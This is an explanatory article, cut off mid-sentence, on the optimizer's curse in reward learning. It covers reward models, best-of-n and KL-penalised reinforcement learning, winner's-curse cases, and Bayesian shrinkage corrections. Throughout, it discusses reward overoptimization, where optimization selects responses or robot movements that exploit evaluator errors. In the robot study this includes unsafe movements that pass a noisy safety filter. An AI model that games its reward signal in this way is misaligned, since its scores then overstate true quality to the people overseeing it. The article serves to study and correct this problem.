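# The optimizer's curse in reward learning: Bayesian shrinkage and uncertainty penalties

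## Reward models, selection and the optimizer's curse

The optimizer's curse arises when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate is too high, even if each estimate is unbiased, because picking the highest favours overestimated options as well as good ones. James Smith and Robert Winkler, decision analysts at Duke University, named the effect in 2006 with business decisions in mind, such as how to develop an oil field.

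The same problem occurs in training language models. Developers tune chat assistants against a *reward model*, a second model that scores how good a response is for a given prompt. The score is an estimate of the response's *true value*, meaning how good the response really is by the standard behind the training data, usually the judgement of the people who compared responses. Tuning favours high-scoring responses, so it selects for errors that raise the score as well as for quality. The *overstatement* is the selected response's score minus its true value. The usual correction subtracts a penalty from scores that seem unreliable, which helps only to the extent that unreliable scores can be identified.

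### How comparisons become scores

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers train a language model to follow instructions, then fit a reward model to human preferences, then optimize the language model against the reward model. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can reward correctness directly. They use reward models for the remaining cases, where the main evidence of quality is that people prefer one response to another.

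The raw material is a pair. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses to it, and marks the better one. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard one, used about 33,000 prompts for this step. To get from choices to scores, developers borrow the Bradley–Terry model from the statistics of paired comparisons. It gives every response a score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B at

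P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

When the two scores are equal, the judge picks A 50% of the time. This rises to 73% when A leads by one point and 88% when A leads by two.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing −log P(chosen over rejected) averaged over all pairs. A pair adds 0.13 to this loss if the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

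The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding five points to both responses changes neither the probability nor the loss. Since annotators compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant, which the training data don't determine. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the loss carries no direct information about whether a response is good in absolute terms, only about which of two should score higher.

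The constant affects comparisons across prompts, such as picking the best 30% of a whole dataset, but not a choice among responses to one prompt. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this with six reward models on 378 prompts, each with four human-rated responses. They subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This left the ranking within each prompt unchanged, but the average helpfulness of the selected 30% fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. So the constants in those models held some information about which prompts had good answers, even though the pairwise loss does not determine them.

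Because a reward model's scores have no fixed zero point, we can measure how much a score overstates the true value only after putting both on the same scale. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators, treated its scores as the true values, and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then shifted every model's scores so that the untuned language model's responses averaged zero, and rescaled the smaller models' scores to match the gold model's confidence.

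### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n*, which draws n responses from the language model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This does not change the language model. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which devote extra computation to a query, often use related techniques.

Reinforcement learning does change the language model. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left to itself this can drift into text that scores well and reads as nonsense, so developers usually maximize

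average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the language model in training (the "policy" in reinforcement learning) and π₀ the model before training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows quickly when π often produces responses that are very unlikely under π₀. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

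Lambert derives an exact solution to this problem for a single prompt. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. A response that scores two points above another gains a factor of about 7 in relative odds when β = 1, and about 55 when β = 0.5. The rescaling cancels any constant added to all of the prompt's scores, so in this ideal case the missing zero point does no more harm than in best-of-n.

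The KL penalty differs from an uncertainty penalty because it penalizes responses that are unusual under the starting model, whether or not the reward model scores them reliably. The two overlap to the extent that reward models do worse on unusual text. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty brought no measurable gain in gold score at a given distance from the starting model and worked much like stopping training early, though they warned that this finding might depend on their settings. Most RLHF implementations still use the penalty, according to the September 2026 version of Lambert's book.

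KL also roughly measures how hard best-of-n optimizes. The divergence of best-of-n from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for the best of 4, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues used. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL to reach the same score, so they advise against using KL to compare the two methods. When they plotted the small reward model's score against the gold score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that best-of-n comes close to the best trade-off between reward and KL that any method could reach. Best-of-n is therefore a fair stand-in for optimization in general, and it is easier to reason about because it is a choice among n options.

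### The result and its proof

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider a decision maker choosing among n options. Option i has a true value μ(i), which is the value that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find. The decision maker has only an estimate V(i) from a more limited analysis. Suppose the estimates are *unbiased*, meaning that whatever the true values are, V(i) would average out to μ(i) over many repetitions of the analysis. If the decision maker takes the option with the highest estimate, that estimate is, on average, at least as high as the option's true value.

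The proof, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out in this form, takes two inequalities. Call the selected option s and the truly best option b. Then

V(s) − μ(s) ≥ V(s) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

The left inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than b, so μ(b) ≥ μ(s). The right one holds because s has the highest estimate. The estimate of b is unbiased, so the last term averages zero, and the first term, the overstatement, therefore averages at least zero. If another option's estimate is sometimes higher than b's, the average overstatement is strictly positive.

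The argument requires unbiasedness only for option b, and the errors can have any shape, differ in size from option to option, and be correlated. The middle term also shows that the winning estimate is, on average, at least as high as the true value of the best option. The average overstatement is therefore at least as large as the average *regret*, the true value of the best option minus the true value of the selected one.

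Smith and Winkler's first example has three options, all worth exactly zero. The estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If they are 0.3, −1.1 and 0.9, the decision maker takes the third option, expects 0.9 and gets 0. The highest estimate is above zero unless all three are below it, so the decision maker expects too much seven times in eight.

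The average takes a few lines. For any three numbers, the highest minus the lowest equals half the sum of the three pairwise gaps. The gap between two independent standard normal draws averages 2/√π, or 1.128. Half of three such gaps is 1.693. By symmetry the highest draw sits as far above zero on average as the lowest sits below it, so the highest averages 0.846. Smith and Winkler round this to 0.85 and call it the *expected disappointment*. It scales with the error, so three equal options always give 85% of the standard deviation of the estimates, and more options give more. (The original paper also had a table for options with unequal true values, with wrong numbers in it. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* that paper, replaced them, and the 0.85 stood.)

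Suppose a language model writes three equally good responses and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best-scoring response will look 0.85 points better than it is. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.85 over an average response means that people should prefer it 70% of the time, but they would actually split evenly because the responses are equally good.

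Even when every estimate is unbiased, the estimate for the option chosen because it scored highest can be biased. Smith and Winkler attribute this to conditioning, in a passage that a commenter quotes under Muehlhauser's essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). Unbiasedness describes the estimates given the true values, but the decision maker has only the estimates and needs the average true value given them. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to compute that average, the posterior mean, from the estimates and a prior assumption about how true values vary.

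### Oil leases and postdecision surprise

The idea behind the optimizer's curse is older than the term. Thaler (1988) credits it to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who wrote in 1971 about auctions of drilling rights. When several companies estimate how much oil lies under the same tract, the one with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so companies tend to win the tracts they have overvalued. Economists call this the *winner's curse*. Thaler suggests demonstrating it to a class by auctioning a jar of coins. The average bid will very likely be well below the value of the coins, and the winning bid above it.

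The engineers claimed that oil companies had earned unexpectedly low returns on offshore leases. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, a survey of the field, recounts how economists have often disputed whether real bidders succumb to the winner's curse. The statistical point is less contentious. *On Competitive Bidding*, a 1975 paper, supported the engineers' reasoning with a mathematical model and extended it to more general cases. Smith and Winkler consider one party estimating many things rather than many parties estimating one thing, but the highest estimate determines the outcome in both cases. Harrison and March had already applied the argument to management in 1984, using the term *postdecision surprise* for the difference between a decision's outcome and what the decision maker expected. Smith and Winkler adopted the term and showed that the surprise is negative on average.

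In a July 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman recalled that "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", a 2007 paper he wrote independently with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, had much the same content as Smith and Winkler's work and had been cited three times since. Smith and Winkler treat one choice among many options, while the 2007 paper considers many choices between two options and estimates the value of the whole set. Gelman stresses that an optimizer can suffer the curse without deciding badly. In the example with three worthless options, no other choice would have done better. The mistake, he says, is to add up the winning estimates and believe the total. The average reward over a batch of prompts, which developers watch during training, is based on such a total.

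### Responses as options

Carried over to reward learning, Smith and Winkler's terms read as follows.

| Decision analysis | Reward learning |
| --- | --- |
| Option | A response to a given prompt |
| True value | How good the response really is; in experiments, often the score of a gold reward model |
| Estimate | The reward model's score |
| Taking the highest estimate | Best-of-n; in a softer form, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty |
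| Expected disappointment | Average overstatement |
| Number of options | n, or for reinforcement learning every response the model might write |

The theorem's assumption of unbiased estimates may fail for reward models. A reward model is trained on a limited set of comparisons, some of them mistaken, and its errors need not average out on the kind of text that optimization produces. If it scores such text too high on average, that bias adds to the curse. A trained reward model also gives the same response the same score every time, so the average in the theorem runs over all the reward models that other comparisons and other random starting points might have produced. The developer has only one of these. If it overrates long answers, for example, an optimizer can exploit the same error on every prompt. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes how the language model can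 then move towards the region where the reward model is unreliable.

Selection can lead to overstatement even when there is only one option. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes a system that tests one change to itself and keeps the change if the measured gain is positive. If the change is actually harmful by an amount e and the measurement error has standard deviation e, the error averages zero over all tests but about 1.53e over the tests in which the system keeps the change. Accepting any response that scores above a threshold leads to overstatement in the same way.

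Reward learning differs from Smith and Winkler's setting in the last row of the table. They imagine estimates that might cost $50,000 in consulting fees, so a company compares a few projects. Another response from a language model takes only one more generation and one more score. The optimizer sets n, the number of responses compared, and raising it makes both good responses and badly overrated ones more likely. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its title with Lambert's book, describes the risk of overrated responses for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning has no n to choose, and the amount of searching depends on β, the learning rate and when somebody stops the run.

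## How large the overstatement is and when it leads to a wrong choice

For a given number of options and a given noise level, the average overstatement is largest when the options are equally good, because the selected option is then always the one with the largest error. If the errors are also independent and normally distributed, the average overstatement depends only on their standard deviation and the number of options. Smith and Winkler's figures, which Ben-Haim reprints, are 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. The average is 2.04 for 30 options and 3.24 for 1,000.

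The growth is slow because large normal errors are rare. The chance that a single error exceeds t standard deviations falls roughly as exp(−t²/2), so n errors include about n · exp(−t²/2) that large. This number drops to one at t = √(2 ln n). *Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) shows that the highest error averages at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations, even if the errors are correlated.

The average highest error among n options approaches √(2 ln n) standard deviations slowly as n grows. For 1,000 options, the formula gives 3.72, but the actual average is 3.24. Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the Convergence Rate of Normal Extremes*, use a finer approximation that subtracts (ln ln n + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln n)), which lowers 3.72 to 3.12. The highest of 1,000 errors tends to be near 3.12, but occasional very large errors raise its average to 3.24.

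Going from two options to four adds 0.47 standard deviations to the overstatement, but going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds only 0.19. The total can still be large. If a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of one point, the best-scoring of 1,000 equally good responses looks, on average, 3.24 points better than it is, which corresponds to a predicted 96% preference over an average response.

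The overstatement grows faster with the number of options if large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. For errors with a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the average overstatement with 1,000 options is about 4.8 standard deviations. Positive correlation between the errors reduces the overstatement. Suppose that two equally good options each get an estimate that is one point too high or one point too low, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the winner's estimate is half a point too high on average. If the errors are always the same, the average overstatement is zero. For normal errors with a correlation of ρ between every pair, the overstatement is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the errors were independent. An error that a reward model makes equally on every response to a prompt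 therefore adds nothing to the curse within that prompt.

### Options that differ

The table that Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007 covers three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. The errors again have a standard deviation of 1. The wrong figures came from a mistake in their simulation.

| Separation Δ | Overstatement, first printed | Overstatement, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
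| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 66% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |

The overstatement still shrinks as the options move apart, but much more slowly than readers of the 2006 paper would expect. At a separation of 1, it is 0.54 rather than 0.22. At a separation of 2, the decision maker picks the best option 92% of the time, but the winning estimate is still 0.21 too high on average.

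### An inflated estimate and a worse choice

An inflated estimate misleads anyone who budgets on it or reports it. A worse choice costs true value, and regret measures that cost. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, who study how companies pick the winner of a randomized experiment, connect the two. With s for the selected option and b for the truly best one, as in the proof of the curse, their identity is

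[V(s) − μ(s)] − [V(s) − μ(b)] = μ(b) − μ(s).

The left bracket is the overstatement. The right bracket is the winning estimate minus the best available true value. Their difference is the regret.

The identity also accounts for Smith and Winkler's mistake. Their simulation probably compared the winning estimate with the true value of the best option instead of the selected one. At a separation of 1, the decision maker picks the middle option about 22% of the time and the worst about 5% of the time, so the average regret is 0.32. Subtracting that from the corrected overstatement of 0.54 gives 0.22, the figure they first printed. The same subtraction reproduces the other withdrawn figures to within 0.02.

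The overstatement is largest when the three options are equal, but regret is zero there because no choice is wrong. Regret peaks at about 0.33 when the separation is around 0.8, where the options differ enough for a mistake to matter but not enough for the estimates to distinguish them reliably. It falls to 0.16 at a separation of 2.

In a simple example of best-of-n, both harms grow with n. Suppose the true values of a language model's responses and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one point. A score is the sum of these two equally variable parts, so on average each contributes half of the winner's lead.

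| | Best of 30 | Best of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winning score, above the average response | 2.89 | 4.58 |
| True value of the selected response | 1.44 | 2.29 |
| Overstatement | 1.44 | 2.29 |
| True value of the best response | 2.04 | 3.24 |
| Regret | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The larger search returns a better response, but it also overstates that response's value more, and the response falls further short of the best candidate. In this model, the expected true value of the chosen response never falls as n rises, because with independent normal errors of equal size, a higher score always implies a higher expected true value.

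### Which correction for which aim

Berman and colleagues tested corrections on simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants, running each setting 20,000 times. They measured the difference between the treatments by Cohen's d, the gap between the true averages divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. The simplest method reports the winner's raw average. *Cross-fitting* picks the winner on one half of the data and estimates its value on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. A *bootstrap* correction resamples the data many times to estimate how far the winning average tends to overshoot, then subtracts that amount. The researchers also ran simulations with 2 to 10 treatments, modelled on data from the A/B testing platform Optimizely, where 82% of treatments had no effect.

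| Aim | d = 0 | d = 0.2 to 0.5 | d = 0.8 | Modelled on Optimizely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unbiased value of the selected option | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Raw average | Cross-fitting |
| Unbiased value of the best option | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Raw average | Cross-fitting or Bayesian shrinkage |
| Low regret | No difference | Raw average | Raw average | Raw average |

No correction beat the raw averages on regret. A bootstrap correction adjusts the winner's estimate after the choice, so it leaves regret unchanged. Cross-fitting has higher regret because each choice uses only half of the data. With 50 participants per treatment and d = 0.5, Berman and colleagues' formula gives a 0.6% chance of picking the worse treatment, which rises to 3.9% when the choice uses only 25 per treatment. Removing bias can also make an estimate more variable. In their example of a company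 testing a challenger against its current version, the corrected estimate may be too noisy to show whether switching is worthwhile.

### Equal noise leaves the choice unchanged

The Bayesian shrinkage in these simulations replaces each estimate with a weighted average of that estimate and the mean of all the estimates. The weight on an option's own estimate is σμ² / (σμ² + s²), where σμ² is the variance of the true values and s² is the variance of that option's error. If every option has the same error variance, every option gets the same weight, so all the estimates move towards the mean by the same proportion and their order stays the same. Subtracting a penalty proportional to s also keeps the order the same, because every option loses the same amount.

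In best-of-n, if the reward model is equally noisy on all n responses, shrinkage selects the same response but gives it a less inflated score. That score matters if a developer compares it with a threshold or reports the average over many prompts. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, equal shrinkage changes the result in the same way as a larger penalty coefficient β. The ideal policy weights responses by exp(r/β), where r is the score, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling β.

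Unequal noise can lead to a wrong choice. A commenter under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50, and its label is exact. The other nine hold 45 coins each, and each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. In the commenter's draw, these nine labels ranged from 36 to 60. The box labeled 60 holds 45 coins, so choosing it gives an overstatement of 15 and a regret of 5. A correction that accounts for the size of the errors could lower the 60 below 50 and avoid this regret, but it requires knowing which labels are noisy.

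### Refugee matching: large gains where none were possible

Refugee resettlement shows how large an overstatement can be when no better choice exists. Several research groups have proposed that resettlement agencies use machine learning to assign refugees to cities in order to raise employment. The groups usually estimate the benefit by adding up the employment their own model predicts under the new assignment. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, tested this method in a simulation where they knew the true benefit.

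One simulation study generated 33,000 past refugees and 43 cities, modeled on real US data. A refugee's chance of finding work was half a personal component and half a city component, with no added benefit from matching particular refugees to particular cities. Since every city had a fixed number of places to fill, every assignment led to the same expected employment, and regret was zero. The researchers trained prediction models on the past cases, used them to assign 1,000 new refugees, and repeated the evaluation 250 times. The model-based method showed gains of around 60%, all of which were overstatement. Earlier studies of real data had reported gains of 22% to 75%.

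The error was moderate for a penalized logistic regression and for random forests, and extreme for gradient-boosted trees. Bastani and colleagues also tried scoring the assignments with models retrained on resampled data. This removed most of the error for the random forests, left a large part of it for the boosted trees and did nothing for the logistic regression, which made the same mistakes each time it was retrained. They warn against ranking the model types on these results, because other versions of the simulation gave a different order.

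Good average accuracy does not prevent the problem. In one of their constructed examples, the outcome rises in a straight line as the dose of a treatment increases from 0, peaks just before the maximum dose of 1 and then drops to zero. A straight line fitted to unlimited data without noise is accurate almost everywhere. If the peak is at 0.99, the optimizer picks a dose of 1, where the line predicts 99.5% of the peak outcome and the true outcome is zero. More data would not remove this error, because it is a bias. The optimizer finds it because the prediction is highest there.

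The simulation does not show that the gains reported for real refugees were false. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), whose group proposed refugee matching in 2018, reanalysed the original data in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. The model-based estimate was a gain of 13.2 percentage points over an employment rate of 33.7%. An estimate that uses no model, and counts only refugees whose actual city matched the recommended one, weighted by how likely that match was, gave 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 28.8. Two methods that combine the model with those actual outcomes gave 9.6 and 10.8 points. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original result, and suggest that their models had already pulled extreme predictions towards the average. The agreement is reassuring, but intervals this wide would also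 fit a true gain of half the reported size.

### Robots: more candidates and a worse choice

In robotics, the error can also affect which movement is chosen. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied best-of-n to a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. At each step, the model proposed up to 75 short movement sequences. A simulator predicted the outcome of each and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the one with the highest score. The researchers added controlled errors to this simulator, either 10 cm of random noise in the predicted object positions or an arm that responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. They then found the selected movement's true value by scoring it again with the same rule in an accurate simulator.

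They ran 60 tasks ten times for each setting. Averaged over the three types of error, going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered the share with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. Choosing among the same 75 candidates with an accurate simulator gave 49.8% and 4.5%. The flawed scores still helped on average, but they gave only about half of the accurate simulator's gain in safe completion and about a fifth of its reduction in violations.

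In some tasks, considering more candidates led to worse choices. When the robot had to place a frying pan and the predicted positions were noisy, going from 5 to 75 candidates raised the average score of the selected movement from 0.119 to 0.196, while its true value fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task, although it always did with an accurate simulator. In a group of obstacle-avoidance tasks with the same noise, going from 30 to 75 candidates raised the score from 0.182 to 0.202 but cut safe completion from 32% to 20%. Khattar and colleagues picked out these examples after seeing the results, and each rests on 10 to 50 runs per setting, so they show that a reversal can happen but give little evidence of how often.

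The clearest evidence comes from decisions where the researchers could compare different values of n, the number of candidates, using the same saved candidates. They discarded every movement that the noisy simulator predicted to be unsafe and chose the highest-scoring one left. The number of chosen movements that were actually unsafe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The larger search found more dangerous movements that the simulator predicted to be safe, so a filter based on those predictions could not remove them.

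## Shrinking reward scores towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use the posterior mean, which depends on an assumed distribution of true values called the *prior*. For a language model's responses to one prompt, the prior gives their average true value and the spread around it. If excellent responses are rare and the reward model often errs, a very high score is more likely to come from an overrated decent response than from an excellent one.

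### The posterior mean

Suppose that the true value μ of a response has a normal distribution with mean m and variance t². The reward model's score x is μ plus an independent normal error with mean zero and variance s². Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible μ by the probability of the observed score if that μ were the true one. The product is proportional to

exp(−(μ − m)² / 2t² − (x − μ)² / 2s²).

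Collecting the terms in μ gives another normal distribution, the *posterior*. Its mean is an average of m and x with weights 1/t² and 1/s², which simplifies to

posterior mean = m + (x − m) · t² / (t² + s²).

The posterior variance is t²s² / (t² + s²). The fraction t² / (t² + s²) is the *shrinkage factor*. When the errors are small compared with the real differences between responses, the factor is close to 1 and shrinkage barely changes the score. When the error variance is four times the variance of the true values, the factor is 0.2, and a response that scores five points above average has an expected true value only one point above average.

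In best-of-16 sampling with m = 0 and both variances equal to 1, the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 independent normal draws lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 2.50. The shrinkage factor is 0.5, so the winner's shrunk score averages 1.25, which matches its average true value. On a single prompt, the shrunk score can still be well off, because the true value varies around it with a standard deviation of 0.71.

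The match follows from how the choice is made. Write X for all n scores together and w for the response with the highest one. The posterior mean M(i) of response i is the average of its true value over all the cases that produce the same scores X. All of these cases have the same winner, because the scores alone determine w. The average true value of the winner over these cases is therefore M(w), and averaging over all possible X gives

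average of [M(w) − μ(w)] = 0.

This argument does not depend on normal distributions or on taking the highest score. It holds for a rule that accepts every response above a threshold, or one that picks at random from the top five. The argument also implies that choosing the response with the highest posterior mean does at least as well on average as any other rule that uses only the scores, because that response has the highest expected true value given those scores.

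The proof needs the real prior and the real distribution of the errors. If a developer computes M from the wrong ones, M(w) is no longer the average true value of the winner. The next table uses the same example, where the true values have a variance of 1, but changes the variance that the developer assumes.

| Assumed variance of true values | Shrinkage factor | Shrunk winner, best of 16 | Shrunk winner, best of 1,000 |
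| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.29 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.00 | 3.67 |
| Unlimited (a "flat" prior) | 1 | 2.50 | 4.58 |

A developer who wrongly assumes a prior variance of 4 overstates the winner's true value by 0.75 in best-of-16 and by 1.38 in best-of-1,000. For a single response drawn at random, the same mistake causes no error on average, because the errors for scores above and below the mean cancel out. Selecting the highest-scoring response makes the error systematic, and it grows with n. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected in general terms that the corrected estimates still depend on prior estimates and on knowing their uncertainty, so the correction might at worst mask old mistakes.

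### Dawid's claim and the replies

The number of candidates does not appear in the formula, so a score of 3 shrinks to 1.5 whether the language model wrote one response or a thousand. In a 1994 paper, the statistician Philip Dawid explained why a Bayesian should expect this. A posterior distribution takes all the data into account, so it is the same whether someone chose a quantity in advance or picked it because the data made it look interesting. Selection does matter in classical statistics, which judges a method by how it would perform over repeated samples.

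Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrated the claim with a simulated screening of ten similar drugs. The true effects had a variance of 1 and the measurement errors a variance of 4, so the shrinkage factor was 0.2. In 500 runs Senn recorded a drug chosen at random from the ten, and in another 500 the drug with the highest measured effect. Senn fitted a line for each group to predict the true effect from the measured one, and the slopes were 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners. The winners had higher measured effects, but a given measured effect implied about the same true effect in both groups.

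Dawid (1994) attributes the clash with intuition to the convenient priors in common use, which build in an unreasonable degree of certainty, and does not conclude that Bayesians can always ignore selection. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, illustrates this excess certainty with samples drawn from a normal prior. Samples of 10 and 100 true values gave poor pictures of the distribution, and even 1,000 gave only a fair one. Anyone who adopts a normal prior with a fixed mean and variance therefore claims to know as much as if they had already seen the true effects of thousands of treatments. The scores of the nine losing drugs add almost no information to that, and the formula leaves them out.

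The losing scores affect the winner's estimate when the statistician is uncertain about the prior. In Senn's second model, the ten drugs belong to a chemical class whose average effect is unknown. Suppose the winner's measured effect is 3, the others average 1, and the error variance is 0.5. The simple formula gives the winner an expected effect of 2. If all drugs in a class were equally effective, the estimate would drop to 1.27 with five drugs and to 1.01 with a hundred, because every measurement would then be of the same effect.

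A prompt plays the same role as a chemical class. Some prompts are easy and get mostly good responses, and others get poor ones. Suppose that half of the variance in true values lies between prompts and half between responses to the same prompt, with a total of 1 and an error variance of 1 as before. The highest-scoring of 16 responses to a prompt then scores 2.16 on average. A developer who fits one prior to all responses to all prompts shrinks this to 1.08, but the winner's true value averages 0.72, because only a third of the variance in scores within a prompt reflects real differences. The correct posterior mean is the prompt's average, estimated from all 16 scores, plus one third of the winner's lead over that average.

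*Demystifying the bias from selective inference* (Lu and Deng, 2016) calculates the size of this mistake using Senn's second model, with ten drugs, an error variance of 4 and half of the variance in true effects shared within the class. A typical winning measurement is 3.25. The simple formula shrinks it to 0.65, but the exact answer is 0.40. If the errors are correlated and the true effects are not, the simple formula instead puts the winner too low. The two biases cancel when true effects and errors are correlated to the same degree. In all these cases, a posterior that uses all the scores needs no further correction for selection, as Dawid said.

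### Priors that only look neutral

Statisticians who know little about a quantity often choose a very wide or flat prior so that the data determine the estimate. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2018) tests how this affects selected results, using a simulation modelled on gene-expression studies. The simulation had 100,000 true effects, most close to zero, each measured with an error of standard deviation 1. A standard screening procedure picked out the 932 largest measurements. Yekutieli then computed 95% intervals, which should contain the true effect 95% of the time. With the real prior, they contained it for 888 of the 932 selected effects, or 95%. With a flat prior, they contained it for 95% of all 100,000 effects but for only 610 of the 932 selected ones, or 65%.

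Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, explain why. A winner's measurement is badly inflated only if its true value is modest. A very wide prior amounts to a belief that the true value is probably large, so the measurement needs no correction. This belief has little influence on the result unless there is selection, in which case it determines the result.

Even the correct prior gives a guarantee only on average across options. In one of Rasines and Young's examples, the true values have a variance of 1, the measurement errors have a variance of 0.2, and only options with positive measurements are selected. An option with a true value of −0.5 is selected 13% of the time. When it is, the Bayesian 90% interval contains −0.5 only about 57% of the time. For a selected option with a true value of −1, the interval never contains the true value. Across all selected options,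 the intervals still contain the true value 90% of the time, because such bad options are seldom selected. Rasines and Young suggest dividing the posterior probability of each possible true value by the chance that an option with that value would be selected. This protects against bad options that are selected by luck, but when the prior is right it lowers the estimates of the other options too much.

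Yekutieli also showed that the right correction depends on how the data came about. In one example, students' abilities and the errors of a test both have a variance of 1, and a college admits everyone who scores above zero. A professor who meets a student with a score of 1 should predict an ability of 0.5, the ordinary shrunk value. If instead every student retook the test until they scored above zero, and the professor saw only that final score, the prediction for a score of 1 would be 0.10.

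Best-of-n over different responses resembles the first case. The second resembles a developer who has a noisy judge score one response many times and keeps only a passing score. Senn's 2013 essay gives a similar example, in which someone splits 200 measurements of one drug into ten groups and reports only the highest group average. A Bayesian who sees only that average has to account for the other nine groups.

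In response to Senn's essay, Dawid said that choosing by optimization can make a conclusion depend far more on the prior, so a prior chosen for convenience may lead to conclusions nobody should believe.

### Estimating the prior from many scores

If the prior matters this much, it is better to estimate it than to assume it. *Empirical Bayes* methods estimate the prior from a large collection of similar cases and then apply it to each one. The variance of the scores is t² + s², so if s² is known, subtracting it gives t². A hierarchical model does this at two levels, estimating the spread between prompts as well as the spread within each. Senn notes that with data on only one group of drugs, we cannot estimate how much groups differ and have to rely on prior belief. A developer with scores for thousands of prompts can estimate the spread between prompts from the data.

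Tweedie's formula avoids assuming any shape for the prior. If the errors are normal with variance s², and p(x) is the density of all observed scores, then

posterior mean = x + s² · (d/dx) log p(x).

The formula comes from differentiating the density p(x), which averages the normal error curve over the true values μ. Differentiating the curve for a given μ multiplies it by (μ − x)/s², so the derivative of p(x) is p(x) times (posterior mean − x)/s². Solving for the posterior mean gives the formula. With a normal prior, the slope of log p is −(x − m)/(t² + s²), and the formula reduces to the ordinary shrinkage rule.

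*Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes its use in genetics, where studies test hundreds of thousands of points in the genome for links to a disease. Researchers sort the test results into bins of equal width and use them to estimate log p. The method needs many results near the score in question. In best-of-1,000 sampling, the highest score lies in the tail of the distribution, where the slope of log p is hardest to estimate, so a developer would have to pool scores from many comparable prompts.

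All these methods need the error variance, which developers cannot estimate from the scores alone. In a randomized experiment, researchers can estimate it from the number of participants and the variation among them. A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so developers need outside evidence, such as human judgements on held-out pairs.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, connect the two quantities. They assume normal true values and independent normal errors and ask how often the reward model ranks two responses correctly. They solve the relation numerically, but it also has a short form. With k as the shrinkage factor,

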